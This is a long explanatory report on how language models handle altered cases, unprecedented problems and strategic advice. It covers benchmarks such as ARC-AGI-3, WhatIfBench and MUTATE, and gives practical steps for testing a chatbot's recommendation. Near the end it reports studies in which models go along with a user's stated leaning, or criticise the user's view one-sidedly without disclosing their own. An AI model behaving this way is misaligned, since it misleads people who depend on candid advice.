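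The cases were also unusually hard. Chen and colleagues selected patients whose two leading diagnoses were almost equally probable, within half a percentage point, so the rates don't apply to ordinary consultations. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96.1 per cent to be sound, but the study compares models only with one another and gives no score for doctors. A pair entered the test only if at least two of three models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, had accepted the new diagnosis when they saw it next to the altered description. All three then often failed to produce that diagnosis unprompted, so recognising that an answer fits the evidence seems to be easier than finding it.

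### Whether longer reasoning helps

A model that reasons before it answers has more chances to notice an unusual detail. In the puzzle study, o3, a reasoning model, solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed and missed only three that GPT-4o solved. But the two models also differ in other ways, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, offers a tighter comparison. The test has 100 questions of 20 kinds, each with a tempting wrong answer. One asks whether to google the troubleshooting steps or ring the provider when the internet connection is down. These were the scores in March 2026:

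| Model | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | not tested |

Extended reasoning raised scores by about three points, far less than the 31-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. It helped with some kinds of question and hurt with others, but each kind has only five questions. Tang describes running each question ten times, but the totals of 300 answers per model imply three runs. With three runs, each kind of question has 15 answers, so three answers can change its score by 20 points. Tang designed the questions to be trivial for people but did not test them on people.

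Telling models to think step by step helped even less in Li and colleagues' paired scenarios, where it changed the case sensitivity of four models by at most 1.3 percentage points in either direction. Some of these models reason by default, so the instruction may have added little.

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026), a study of public policy, tests whether reasoning helps less when common sense suggests the wrong answer. It uses 40 published findings from economics and social science. Some are what most people would expect, such as the finding that extending public health insurance increases the use of health care. Others are surprising. When day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because the fine turned a moral duty into a service they could buy. In May 2026, four models answered questions about these findings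 ten times under each of five prompts.

On the harder questions, models had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on the expected findings but by only 13.8 points on the surprising ones, from 70 to 83.8 per cent. One suggested explanation is that intuition shapes the first step of the reasoning and the later steps only partly correct it.

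Averaged over all prompts, however, models answered hard questions about surprising findings correctly about as often as those about expected ones (69 per cent compared with 68.2 per cent). On the surprising findings, GPT-5.2 reached 94.5 per cent, compared with 73.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 64.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43.2 per cent for GPT-4.1. The hard questions covered only eight surprising findings. Models averaged about 79 per cent on six of them but did much worse on the day-care fines (39 per cent) and a study linking laws on carrying concealed handguns to more violent crime (38 per cent). Three people who classified the findings also agreed only loosely on which ones were surprising.

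The day-care study is among the most cited in behavioural economics, so a lack of text about it probably doesn't explain the low score. Taking the majority answer from ten attempts raised accuracy on the surprising findings only from 69 to 71.9 per cent, because models tended to repeat the same mistake.

The newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in these tests, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, date from April 2026. Scores on BrainBench rose from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, which suggests that the stronger models of late 2026 would get more of these questions right. The car-wash question is now so famous that a model may have learned the answer, so an unfamiliar pair of scenarios is a better test.

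### Do these errors show a lack of reasoning?

Some people get the car-wash question wrong too. Wunderlich had a survey company ask 10,000 people, and 71.5 per cent correctly chose driving, about the same as GPT-5. Seven of the 53 models did better.

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) compared 142 people with 46 models on short everyday scenarios. Each question offered two possible endings, so guessing would be right half the time. People averaged 71 per cent correct, while GPT-5.2 scored 87 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90 per cent.

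Small changes of wording led both people and models to make mistakes. When soup was on the stove and Ali turned on the stove, nearly everyone answered that the soup would get warmer. When the soup was on the table, it should have got colder, but people and models often still chose "warmer". The type of food or drink also made a large difference: 79 per cent of people answered correctly when coffee was on the table, but fewer than 1 per cent did when it was stew. When the researchers repeated questions with a second group of 70 people, those who had got a question wrong were much more likely to get it wrong again, so the errors were not just lapses of attention.

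If failing on an altered case proved that a model only matches patterns and doesn't reason, as critics often claim, the same would be true of most people in this study. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude instead that people and models both rely heavily on patterns when they think about everyday events. They also switched off parts of Gemma, a small open model. Switching off the parts that respond to the particular objects in a scenario reduced the similarity between Gemma's answers and people's more than switching off the parts that respond to the relations between objects. They could not test the most accurate models this way, and those models' errors were less like people's.

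Some of the human "errors" may be reasonable readings of an odd text. Someone who reads that stew is on the table and Ali turns on the stove may assume that Ali is about to heat the stew, since there would otherwise be little reason to mention the stew. The researchers acknowledge that the scenarios are somewhat ambiguous. A score of 71 per cent is therefore better evidence of how people read very short stories than of how a pharmacist reads a prescription.

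The comparison with people shows that a single such error doesn't prove a model cannot reason. But success on the usual version of a problem is still poor evidence of success on an altered one, which matters more to someone who needs advice. The fact that people also make mistakes doesn't make the advice any safer, especially when the alternative is a specialist who handles such exceptions every week. About three in ten people chose walking, whereas 33 models chose it every time, so a second model may repeat the first one's mistake. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the weaker open models tended to fail on the same requests.

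### What makes a professional case risky

The job offer shows the most basic warning sign, which is a very common type of case with one short exception. Much has been written about how to handle standard leases, routine insurance claims and ordinary dismissals, and that advice usually fits. But a single clause in the lease or a date in the employment record can make it wrong, even when the document looks ordinary. The same problem can occur in diagnosis when a rare condition shares most of its symptoms with a common one.

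The risk grows when the user states a goal but leaves out a requirement that seems too obvious to mention. Suppose a solicitor asks whether to email a document to a registry or send it by courier, and mentions speed and cost but not that the registry accepts only signed originals. The model may compare the options on speed and cost and recommend email. Including figures can make this mistake more likely, because the model may focus on the calculation. A buyer who gives prices, delivery times and discounts for two suppliers may get a careful comparison that leaves out whether both are licensed to sell the product.

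A prompt can also push the model towards the wrong answer. In the policy study, accuracy on the surprising findings fell from 70 to 41.6 per cent when the prompt mentioned an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect. A manager who writes that everyone on the team favours the usual approach may have the same effect by accident. Long instructions around a question can also lead to wrong answers, as the car-wash follow-up showed, and many workplace chatbots add such instructions where the user can't see them.

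A model can also make the opposite mistake, treating a case as exceptional when it only looks that way. A contract may mention a penalty that no longer applies, or a patient may report an allergy that tests have since ruled out, and the model may then recommend a precaution that wastes time or money and protects nobody. Neither mistake is easy to spot in a single reply, because the explanation usually reads well and its reasons may all be true. Changing the fact in question and asking again can reveal both, as the section on testing advice describes.

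## Rare problems and problems without precedent

The altered cases in the last section misled models because they resembled well-known problems. A problem that resembles nothing in the training text can't mislead a model in this way, but the training text also has no ready answer to it. In *Mean Articulation Machines* (Strategy Science), McBride (2026) argues that language models with their current design "will never make scientific or strategic breakthroughs".

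### The case against new ideas

McBride argues that training gives a high probability to what people have written often and almost none to what they have written rarely. The software then draws each token from among the probable ones, so an unusual idea has little chance at either stage. He calls the models "mean articulation machines" because they express the central tendency of what people have written on a subject, though he uses "mean" loosely.

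He also ranks a business strategist's tasks by how hard they are for a model. Summaries, standard frameworks and simple combinations of familiar ideas are easy. Explaining a surprising observation, working out causes and planning far ahead are hard. The hardest task is finding a good new idea that contradicts several widely held beliefs.

McBride's main example is the iPhone of 2007. It had no keyboard, a battery that users couldn't remove, a glass screen, a slightly reduced desktop operating system and a slower network connection than its rivals. Each choice went against what the industry believed. McBride argues that a model trained on text from 2006 would have proposed something like a better BlackBerry. He makes the same argument about special relativity, in which Einstein rejected absolute time and the ether. In his view, telling a model to reject accepted beliefs wouldn't help, because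 nobody knows beforehand which ones to reject.

Both examples are thought experiments, since McBride did not train a model on text from 2006 or 1905. His history of the iPhone also shows that few people would have passed the test. Microsoft's chief executive laughed at the idea of typing on glass, and Nokia's analysts listed the missing keyboard as a weakness. Without a chatbot, most people who want advice on strategy would ask a colleague or a consultant, who would probably have missed the iPhone too.

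It is also doubtful that rare ideas require improbable words. An unusual conclusion can become probable at the end of a chain of ordinary steps, just as a long calculation can end in a number that nobody has written down before. Only experiments can show whether models do this in practice, and tests published since McBride submitted his article in May 2025 cover several of the tasks he lists as hard.

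### Games without instructions

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of computer games with no stated rules or goal. The player is an agent, a program in which a language model chooses the actions. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the agent receives at each turn one or more grids of 64 by 64 coloured cells, its progress through the levels, and the available actions, such as direction keys, clicks or undo. The agent has to work out what the shapes represent, what the actions do and what completes a level. The foundation published 25 of the games and held others back for official tests.

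A player earns credit for completing a level and loses some of it for wasting moves. As *Algebraic World Model* (2026) explains, the score for a completed level is

(h / a)²

where h is the number of actions in a human baseline and a is the number the agent took. An agent that needs 40 actions where the baseline is 20 scores (20/40)², or 25 per cent. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. A total of 100 per cent means that the agent completed every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

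The best official score at the launch was 0.51 per cent, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the next OpenAI model: 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, and 99.9 per cent with one that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. Later models followed the same pattern:

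| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores in the last three rows come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's results of 4 December. The 97.7 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that does not name the harness. The model's standard score is 81.2 per cent, so the higher figure presumably came from a harness that preserves reasoning.

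Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses. With the same harness, the score still rose eightfold in two months, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

Smaller models still score lower. The foundation lists 2.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 5.5 in October and 2.6 per cent for Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, in November. Different harnesses may account for part of the gap, but the best results may not apply to a small, cheap model provided by an employer.

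Good software can make up for some of this. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model compressed to fit on limited hardware. The system scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, running on a single graphics card within nine hours and without internet access.

### What the harness changes

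OpenAI examined its low July score in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, which is enough for at most 42 screens of 4,096 cells each.

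OpenAI then kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates from game records that the average human tester would score 48 per cent.

Astra benefited more from keeping its earlier reasoning than from thinking longer about each move. It scored 96.7 per cent with the reasoning-preserving harness and the lowest reasoning setting, 34 points more than with the standard harness and the highest setting. Its best run was also cheaper, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

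The score depends so much on the harness, the software around the model, that it may not count as a score for the model itself. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, objects to harnesses that are made for the test or contain knowledge of it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings that are open to every developer, and OpenAI's two settings meet that condition. People who want advice use a model and its harness together, so the combined score is more relevant to them, provided that their harness is similar to the one tested.

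OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT, but a company's in-house chatbot might delete old messages. If a user mentions the fixed-salary clause in the first of forty messages, such a chatbot could recommend negotiating at the end of the conversation because the clause is no longer in the text it reads. A summary of the earlier messages could also leave out the clause.

### How a model works out the rules

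Suppose the screen of an invented game shows a red square, a grey line and a green corner. The agent presses "up", and the square moves up one cell. The agent notes a tentative rule that "up" moves the square, and it predicts that the grey line will block the way. It presses "up" again. If the square passes through and the line turns blue, the prediction was wrong, and the agent needs a rule that fits everything it has seen.

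Many of the best systems write such rules as a program f that calculates the next state of the game:

next state = f(current state, action)

The agent runs the program on every move it has recorded, compares the results with what happened, and revises the program until they match. It can then try out plans inside the program without using up moves in the game. Zeng and colleagues compare this method to the way physicists work, since the agent must decide what the objects are before it can find the laws that govern them.

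Researchers have used different harness designs to make agents test their guesses. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), the agent attaches a prediction to each batch of moves, so each batch tests that prediction. Frieder's agents keep files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. *Algebraic World Model*, which used Claude Opus 5, recorded 742 pieces of executable code for the rules of the 25 public games and withdrew 143, about one in five, during revision. GPT-6 Astra also turned the games into logical rules and developed its own shorthand for the rules.

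These harnesses produced large gains. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1 per cent in the NVIDIA harness, compared with 13.3 per cent in the official one, although the budgets differed. But these results come from the published games, and *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) warns that models released after the games appeared may have been trained on material about them. Some developers also gave their systems extra attempts. Zeng and colleagues reran every game on which their system had scored below 80 and kept the better result. For 22 of the 25 games, the official runs in *Algebraic World Model* followed unofficial sessions. The foundation's tests on unpublished games are better evidence, and the best models score nearly perfectly on those too.

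These results contradict part of McBride's argument. He writes that models can imitate the search for an explanation but seem to fail when a case doesn't match what they have seen before. In ARC-AGI-3, the best models found explanations for unfamiliar games and used them to plan. The games are small and closed, and people can solve them too, so solving them is a much smaller achievement than creating the iPhone. But it shows that a model isn't restricted to answers found in its training text.

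### Proofs that nobody had written

Open conjectures in mathematics offer another test, because their proofs can't be in the training text. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol has proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open since the 1970s. It concerns networks of points joined by lines, in which no single line is the only link between two parts of the network. The conjecture states that every such network has a collection of loops that together use each line exactly twice. In the network formed by a cube's edges, the outlines of the six faces are such a collection, because every edge borders two faces. Most networks don't fit together into a solid like this, which makes the general case harder to prove.

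Faisal reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. This collaboration is harder to use as evidence about models alone. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes before its release.

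McBride attributes much of the models' success in advanced mathematics to recombining patterns, and doubts that they construct new arguments. Every proof builds on known definitions and methods, so the new proofs could also be called recombinations. But if recombination can settle a question that experts had failed to settle for fifty years, calling a model's work recombination no longer helps a user identify what the model cannot do.

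McBride's narrower claim is about ideas that contradict several settled beliefs at once. The proofs don't test this claim, because many mathematicians already expected both conjectures to be true. McBride acknowledges that no benchmark measures this ability in people or machines. He therefore bases his "never" on reasoning from the models' design, the same reasoning that led him to expect weakness on original proofs. ARC Prize is developing a test for early 2027, ARC-AGI-4, which is meant to cover what the organisers call the "invention gap", tasks that can't be solved by applying known ideas.

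### Rare facts and rare diseases

Somebody already knows the answer to a rare problem, but a language model may not, and it can't always work the answer out by reasoning. *Mean Articulation Machines* cites a test by McCoy and colleagues in which models gave the right birthday for 99 per cent of very famous people, such as Jeff Bezos, but for only about 23 per cent of people who seldom appear in text. The test dates from 2023, and the best models of late 2026 would probably know more of the birthdays, but they still couldn't deduce one they had never seen.

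A language model may lack the rules of a small jurisdiction. For example, an employer in Jersey may ask how much notice to give a member of staff. The answer cannot be worked out from English law, but a model that lacks Jersey's rule may give the English one, much as the models tested by Abdallah and colleagues often picked the most famous name when none of the names was right. Greater skill at mathematics would not fix this. The remedy is to put the rule in the prompt, by search or by hand.

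Rare diseases leave more room for reasoning, because a doctor can narrow down the candidates with questions and tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study that the company published in Science on 22 October 2026, comparing its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both could ask questions and order tests before they named a disease. Microsoft reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it reports 80 per cent for the system and 47 per cent for the physicians.

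A simulation leaves out much of what makes diagnosis difficult. Real patients forget symptoms or hide them, test results arrive late, and a wrong guess can cause harm. Diagnosis is also only the start of treatment. A patient with a puzzling illness might well see a specialist, who could do better than a generalist. The result applies to a system designed for diagnosis and may not hold for a general chatbot that receives one message about a symptom.

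This result may be so much better than those for the altered diagnoses in the last section partly because the system could ask for more evidence. The earlier models had to make a diagnosis from a fixed description and often kept to the usual one for such cases. A system that can order a test has a chance to find out that its first idea was wrong. This explanation is tentative because the two studies used different models and cases.

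### When the usual method stops working

Two other tests from 2026 give McBride more support, though both used models that came before the large gains on ARC-AGI-3. In MUTATE, a text-based test similar to an escape room, an agent has to reach a goal after the obvious approach has failed. *Beyond One Path* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes ten scenarios with a total of 56 solutions. In one scenario, the agent can put on protective clothing and remove a beehive, calm the bees with smoke from a burning newspaper, call an expert whose number is on a flyer, or lure the swarm to a tree in the garden. The agent gets four attempts at each scenario, and the researchers block every solution it has already used.

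Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 53.6 per cent of the solutions, the most of any model. GPT-5.4 found 48.2 per cent and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini found 16.1 per cent. People averaged 79.9 per cent. When a method stopped working, models tended to try a different tool with the same method. For example, an agent that had failed to drive bees away with one liquid might try another liquid, when it needed to calm the bees or get help. In other cases, an agent made the right tool but used it on the most visible object, when it needed to use it somewhere else first.

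This closely resembles a common problem at work. A manager whose pay offer has failed to keep an employee may need to change the person's hours or supervisor, since a larger offer would only repeat the first idea. But the harness again accounts for some of the difficulty, because the agents could remember only ten steps and Claude's attempts averaged about 27. People took about 34 steps, without this memory limit.

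Park and colleagues also tested a different harness, which keeps a list of failed actions for each object. When the agent gets stuck, the harness hides the goal and the failures and prompts the model to list two to four things it could do with the available tools. It then shows the goal and the failures again and has the model choose. All four models tested this way found more solutions. This suggests the models could produce other methods but did so less often when the prompt included the goal and their past failures. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 may score higher than the models of early 2026.

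WhatIfBench comes closer to the questions that people ask advisers, because its questions have no single correct answer. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 questions about altered worlds, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. A good answer has to keep to the premise and explain how each consequence leads to the next. Of the six models tested, GPT-5.5 scored highest with 64.6 per cent, Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 59.1 per cent, and GLM-5.1 scored lowest with 52 per cent. Common faults included leaving out links between cause and effect and drifting back to the world as it is.

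The score is the average of two measures. For the first, software breaks the answer into claims and calculates the share of causal links that the text explicitly supports. For the second, a grader gives marks for qualities such as keeping to the premise, covering the main mechanisms and admitting uncertainty. An answer can lose marks for leaving out a step that a reader would easily supply, or gain them for a clearly stated link that is false, so GPT-5.5's score of 64.6 per cent doesn't mean that about a third of its predictions were wrong.

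GPT-5.5 scored 72.8 per cent on the measure of causal links for science and technology but 57.4 per cent for history and society, which are closer to most business decisions. The graders' marks for these subjects differed by only two points. GPT-5.4 did all the grading, so the top model came from the same company as its grader. The main results compare models only with one another, so they can't show whether a historian or a consultant would have scored more than 64.6 per cent. GPT-5.5 scored just 0.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the official harness, compared with 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September.

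### Why advice may be harder than a proof

Why would models that can prove old conjectures still give stock advice about a reorganisation? One possible explanation is that the successes took place under conditions that advice seldom meets. No study has tested this directly, and it is an inference from comparing the tasks:

| Task | Feedback on the way | Check on the answer | Cost of a failed attempt | Facts needed |
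|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar game | The screen changes after each move | The level ends | A few moves | The player can find them by playing |
| Open conjecture | Errors in a step come to light | Experts or software can verify the proof | Computing time | The statement and known mathematics |
| Simulated diagnosis | Test results | The examiner knows the disease | A lower score | The system can ask for them |
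| Advice on a reorganisation | Little until months later | People may never agree | Staff resign or lose trust | Some exist only in people's memories |

Many attempts are valuable only where somebody can recognise a good one. If a model has probability p of finding a solution in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of finding at least one in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 95 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 3,000 attempts. When the problem is to prove a theorem, software can check each attempt and keep a correct proof. A manager with 3,000 plans for a reorganisation has no software that can pick out the best one. If she chooses the plan that comes up most often, she gets the model's default answer and misses a better plan that comes up once in 1,000 attempts. The frequency bias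 that McBride describes therefore matters most when nobody can check the answers.

He is also right that text cannot supply facts that nobody wrote down. Anyone who plays a game long enough can learn its rules, but a former manager's unwritten promise to her team won't appear on any screen.

In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, published in the same issue of Strategy Science, Csaszar (2026) reaches the related conclusion that AI can do strategy if people make strategy verifiable. He doesn't expect this to happen through a chief executive asking a chatbot for the next move. Csaszar also led the Kickstarter study, in which models predicted which projects would raise the most money.

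Two earlier results do not fit the explanation neatly. In the battery company simulation, the models played eight rounds, and several strong ones still invested too little in the new technology. In the Kickstarter study, the models got no feedback and still ranked projects better than experienced people did. Feedback can fail to correct a habit, especially in a single short run, and common patterns can be enough to predict an outcome that depends on what thousands of people like.

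A direct test would use a simulated business in an invented industry, so that no model could know the answer from its training text. It would change one condition at a time. In one version, the model would see the results of each decision before making the next, and in another it would see only the final result. Some runs would let the model start again. Some would provide every relevant fact at the start, while others would hold back a few until the model asked the right person. Human specialists would play the same versions. If models did about as well without feedback, repeated attempts and complete facts, the lack of these conditions would not explain the weakness of their advice.

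## Testing advice before acting on it

A manager can't put her question to specialists in a simulated industry, but she can change one fact in it, ask again and compare the answers. Take an invented firm that makes office chairs and has to choose between a premium range and a low-cost one. Its sales director describes the firm to a chatbot, which recommends the premium range. These steps, in this order, would tell her more about that recommendation:

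| Step | Cost | Result that calls for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the stock answer before asking | A few minutes | The advice adds nothing to it |
| Ask in several fresh sessions, and ask a second model | Five to ten requests | The recommendation varies |
| Change one decisive fact | As many requests again, and some thought about which fact | The recommendation stays the same |
| Reverse the order of the options | Nothing extra, if half of the earlier requests use each order | The recommendation follows the position |
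| Ask for the strongest case for the rejected option | One or two requests, and the reading | The case depends on a condition that nobody has checked |
| Check the facts and sources | An hour or more | A fact behind the recommendation is false, outdated or irrelevant here |

### Write down the stock answer

Before opening the chatbot, the director writes down the advice she would expect any adviser to give a chair maker, which is to go premium because design and quality are harder to copy than a low price. She does this first because, after reading a fluent reply, she will find it hard to remember how much of it she could have predicted. She can also ask the chatbot the short question, with no details about the firm, in a separate session. If the detailed question gets the same recommendation for the same reasons, her details made no visible difference, though the advice may still be right.

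She should also list the facts that make her firm unusual and what each one ought to change. She should include her own preference, so that she can keep it out of the prompt. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models. They first made each model choose a side, six times per question, and then asked the questions in new conversations as a user who leaned one way or the other. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller open models mostly went along with the user, while Grok 4.6 pushed towards its own side. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88 per cent of their replies. The questions included software design but not business strategy, where the pattern may differ. Still, if a director writes that she is drawn to the premium range, a model may simply repeat her opinion.

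### Ask again, and ask another model

The director next sends the same text several times, each time in a fresh session with the chatbot's memory switched off.

Five identical replies don't establish that a model has a firm default. A model that recommends the premium range only 55 per cent of the time will recommend it in all five replies about once in every 20 sets of five (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Consistency also doesn't measure correctness, so if 18 of 20 replies recommend the premium range, that doesn't mean it has a 90 per cent chance of being the better choice.

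The second model should get the original question without the first model's answer, because a suggestion can mislead a model. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, had three models navigate 96 grid maps, with and without a suggested route. Even when a model could see the whole map and all the rewards, a misleading suggestion lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points for Command A and 14 for GPT-4.1-mini. Neither is a leading model, and a grid map is very different from a business plan, but leaving out the first answer takes no extra work.

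Asking a model to grade its own advice has a smaller drawback. Satla and Nagaraj found that, across 40 model versions, the same text scored about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed it to the model itself rather than to another model.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent advisers. On the car-wash question, for example, most of 53 models made the same mistake of recommending walking. Disagreement is often more useful, because it may mean that the choice is close or that the models' answers rest on different assumptions about the firm. Asking each model what would change its answer can help to tell which.

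### Change one decisive fact

In the invented example, local councils buy the firm's chairs, and the director writes in her prompt that they score bids on both quality and price. She sends the prompt 20 times, and 18 replies recommend the premium range. She then changes only the sentence about scoring, so that the councils must accept the cheapest bid that meets a fixed specification. Extra quality now earns the firm nothing, and low cost should win. She sends the new version 20 times, and 17 replies still recommend the premium range.

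The case sensitivity is the difference between the two shares, 90 minus 85, or 5 percentage points. With so few runs, chance alone could produce a difference of that size. A common approximation for the margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. The factor 1.96 gives the usual 95 per cent interval. Here the margin is 1.96 × √(0.0045 + 0.0064), or about 20 points. Had the premium range fallen to 4 of 20 replies, the result would look quite different:

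| | Quality and price count | Cheapest bid wins | Fall | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model barely responds | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 5 points | about 20 |
| Model responds strongly | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 70 points | about 22 |

The 5-point result is compatible with no effect or a modest one, but not with the reversal that the new sentence requires. The formula is rough when shares are close to 0 or 100 per cent, but the error is too small to change this conclusion.

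Few people will send 40 requests by hand, and they seldom need to, because a few runs can catch a complete reversal. Suppose the director sends each version five times and gets the premium range every time from the original and never from the altered version. If the fact had no influence, the chance that all five premium replies would come from the original is 1 in 252. With three runs of each version, it is 1 in 20. Small shifts take many more runs to measure, about 330 of each version to estimate a 5-point change to within 5 points.

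The director can run this test without knowing which strategy is right for her real firm. She only needs an altered version so extreme that the right answer is obvious. That is why the councils in it must take the cheapest bid. A model that misses an extreme change is unlikely to weigh a subtler one well. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because a model can respond to an absolute rule and still misjudge a market where price counts for 60 per cent of the score.

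#### When the advice doesn't change

Advice that stays the same when the details change can still be right. The 17 replies were wrong about the altered firm, but the premium range may well suit the real one. The director has learned that the recommendation didn't depend on how councils choose, so she needs other reasons to accept it.

She may also have picked a fact that isn't decisive. If councils account for a tenth of sales, a premium range could make sense however they buy. She should read the reasons in the replies before concluding that the model missed the point. Some may propose selling the premium chairs to private companies and leaving the tenders to rivals, which would be sensible in the altered case.

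#### When the advice changes

A model's answer can change even when the question stays the same. Satla and Nagaraj gave GPT-4o 50 questions with known answers, then asked them again with the answer options relabeled, for example with different letters. Eleven answers changed. When they repeated the original questions unaltered, four answers changed. Without that repeat, someone might have attributed all eleven changes to the labels.

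Wording can also change the advice when the facts stay the same. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), an experiment on product recommendations, gave a made-up brand the same specifications as a real one that the models normally recommended, then added sales copy to the made-up brand's description. Copy that resembled evidence, such as clinical-trial claims or user testimonials, overturned the usual recommendation 50 to 73 per cent of the time. Open sales pressure, such as a warning about scarcity, did so only about 10 to 13 per cent of the time.

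So the director's altered sentence should match the original in length and tone. If she writes that councils "absolutely must" take the cheapest bid, she is testing her emphasis as well as the fact. As a control, she can also move the factory to another town. This should not change the advice, so any change gives her an idea of the noise. A second control, which tests for the opposite mistake, is to add that councils publish the winning price but still score quality. If the model then switches to recommending low cost, it has reacted to the mention of price.

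### Reverse the options

The trendslop researchers found that reversing the order of two strategies could change a model's choice. The size of this effect varies greatly between models. Satla and Nagaraj gave 41 model versions 60 reasoning questions and reordered the answer options. They also repeated the questions unchanged to see how many answers would change anyway. In one group of 18 versions, reordering changed about 8 more answers per 100 than repetition did. The difference was about 17 per 100 in a group of 10 versions and less than 1 per 100 in a group of 13. The groups differed in both their models and their settings, so we can't tell from these figures why reordering had so little effect in some of them.

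Discounting whichever option comes first isn't a safe correction. When the same researchers had models choose among meaningless labels, Grok 3 chose the first one in all 50 requests. But across 711 combinations of model, task and labels, the models favoured the first position in 266 and avoided it in 211.

The director can send half of her requests with "premium or low cost" and half with "low cost or premium", and count the two halves separately. If the model picks the premium range 10 times out of 10 when it comes first and 1 time out of 10 when it comes second, it is mostly choosing whichever option comes first, which the combined figure of 11 in 20 would hide. Getting the same recommendation in both orders is only weak evidence that it is right, because a model can consistently give a wrong default answer. The test also needs a fixed list of options, and adding a list to an open question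 may discourage the model from suggesting other options.

### Ask for the case against

The University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, a summary of the trendslop study, advises managers to ask for strong arguments for the less fashionable option. This takes little effort and can turn up considerations that the first reply left out. However, the persuasiveness of the resulting arguments is almost no evidence of which option is better. When Pradhan and colleagues asked six models for the best argument for an assigned side, all of them argued either side at nearly full strength. They averaged 3.87 on a scale where 4 means full compliance with the request, and their own preferences had almost no visible effect.

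A model can respond differently when asked to argue for an option than when asked to help someone decide. Qwen3.8-27B, when made to choose between REST and GraphQL, two ways of connecting software, picked REST. It wrote a strong argument for GraphQL on request, but when a user who leaned towards GraphQL asked for help deciding, it argued for REST.

When the user leaned against the model's own choice, 46 per cent of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16 per cent when the user and the model agreed. Of the critical replies, 85 per cent didn't mention that the model had a view. A user can find out which way a model leans by making it choose several times, in sessions where she hasn't revealed her own preference.

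The director should therefore ask for a case for each range, at the same length, and look for conditions she can check. The case for the low-cost range might depend on the factory running at full capacity, which she can look up in an afternoon. If she judges the two cases by how convincing they sound, she could abandon a good decision.

### Check the facts and sources

Checking takes the most time, so it makes sense to begin with the claims that would reverse the recommendation if they were false. For the chair maker, a claim about how councils award contracts matters more than one about the growth of the furniture market. For each such claim, the director has to find out whether the source exists, supports the claim, is current, and applies to her firm, since a correct account of tenders in one country can be useless in another.

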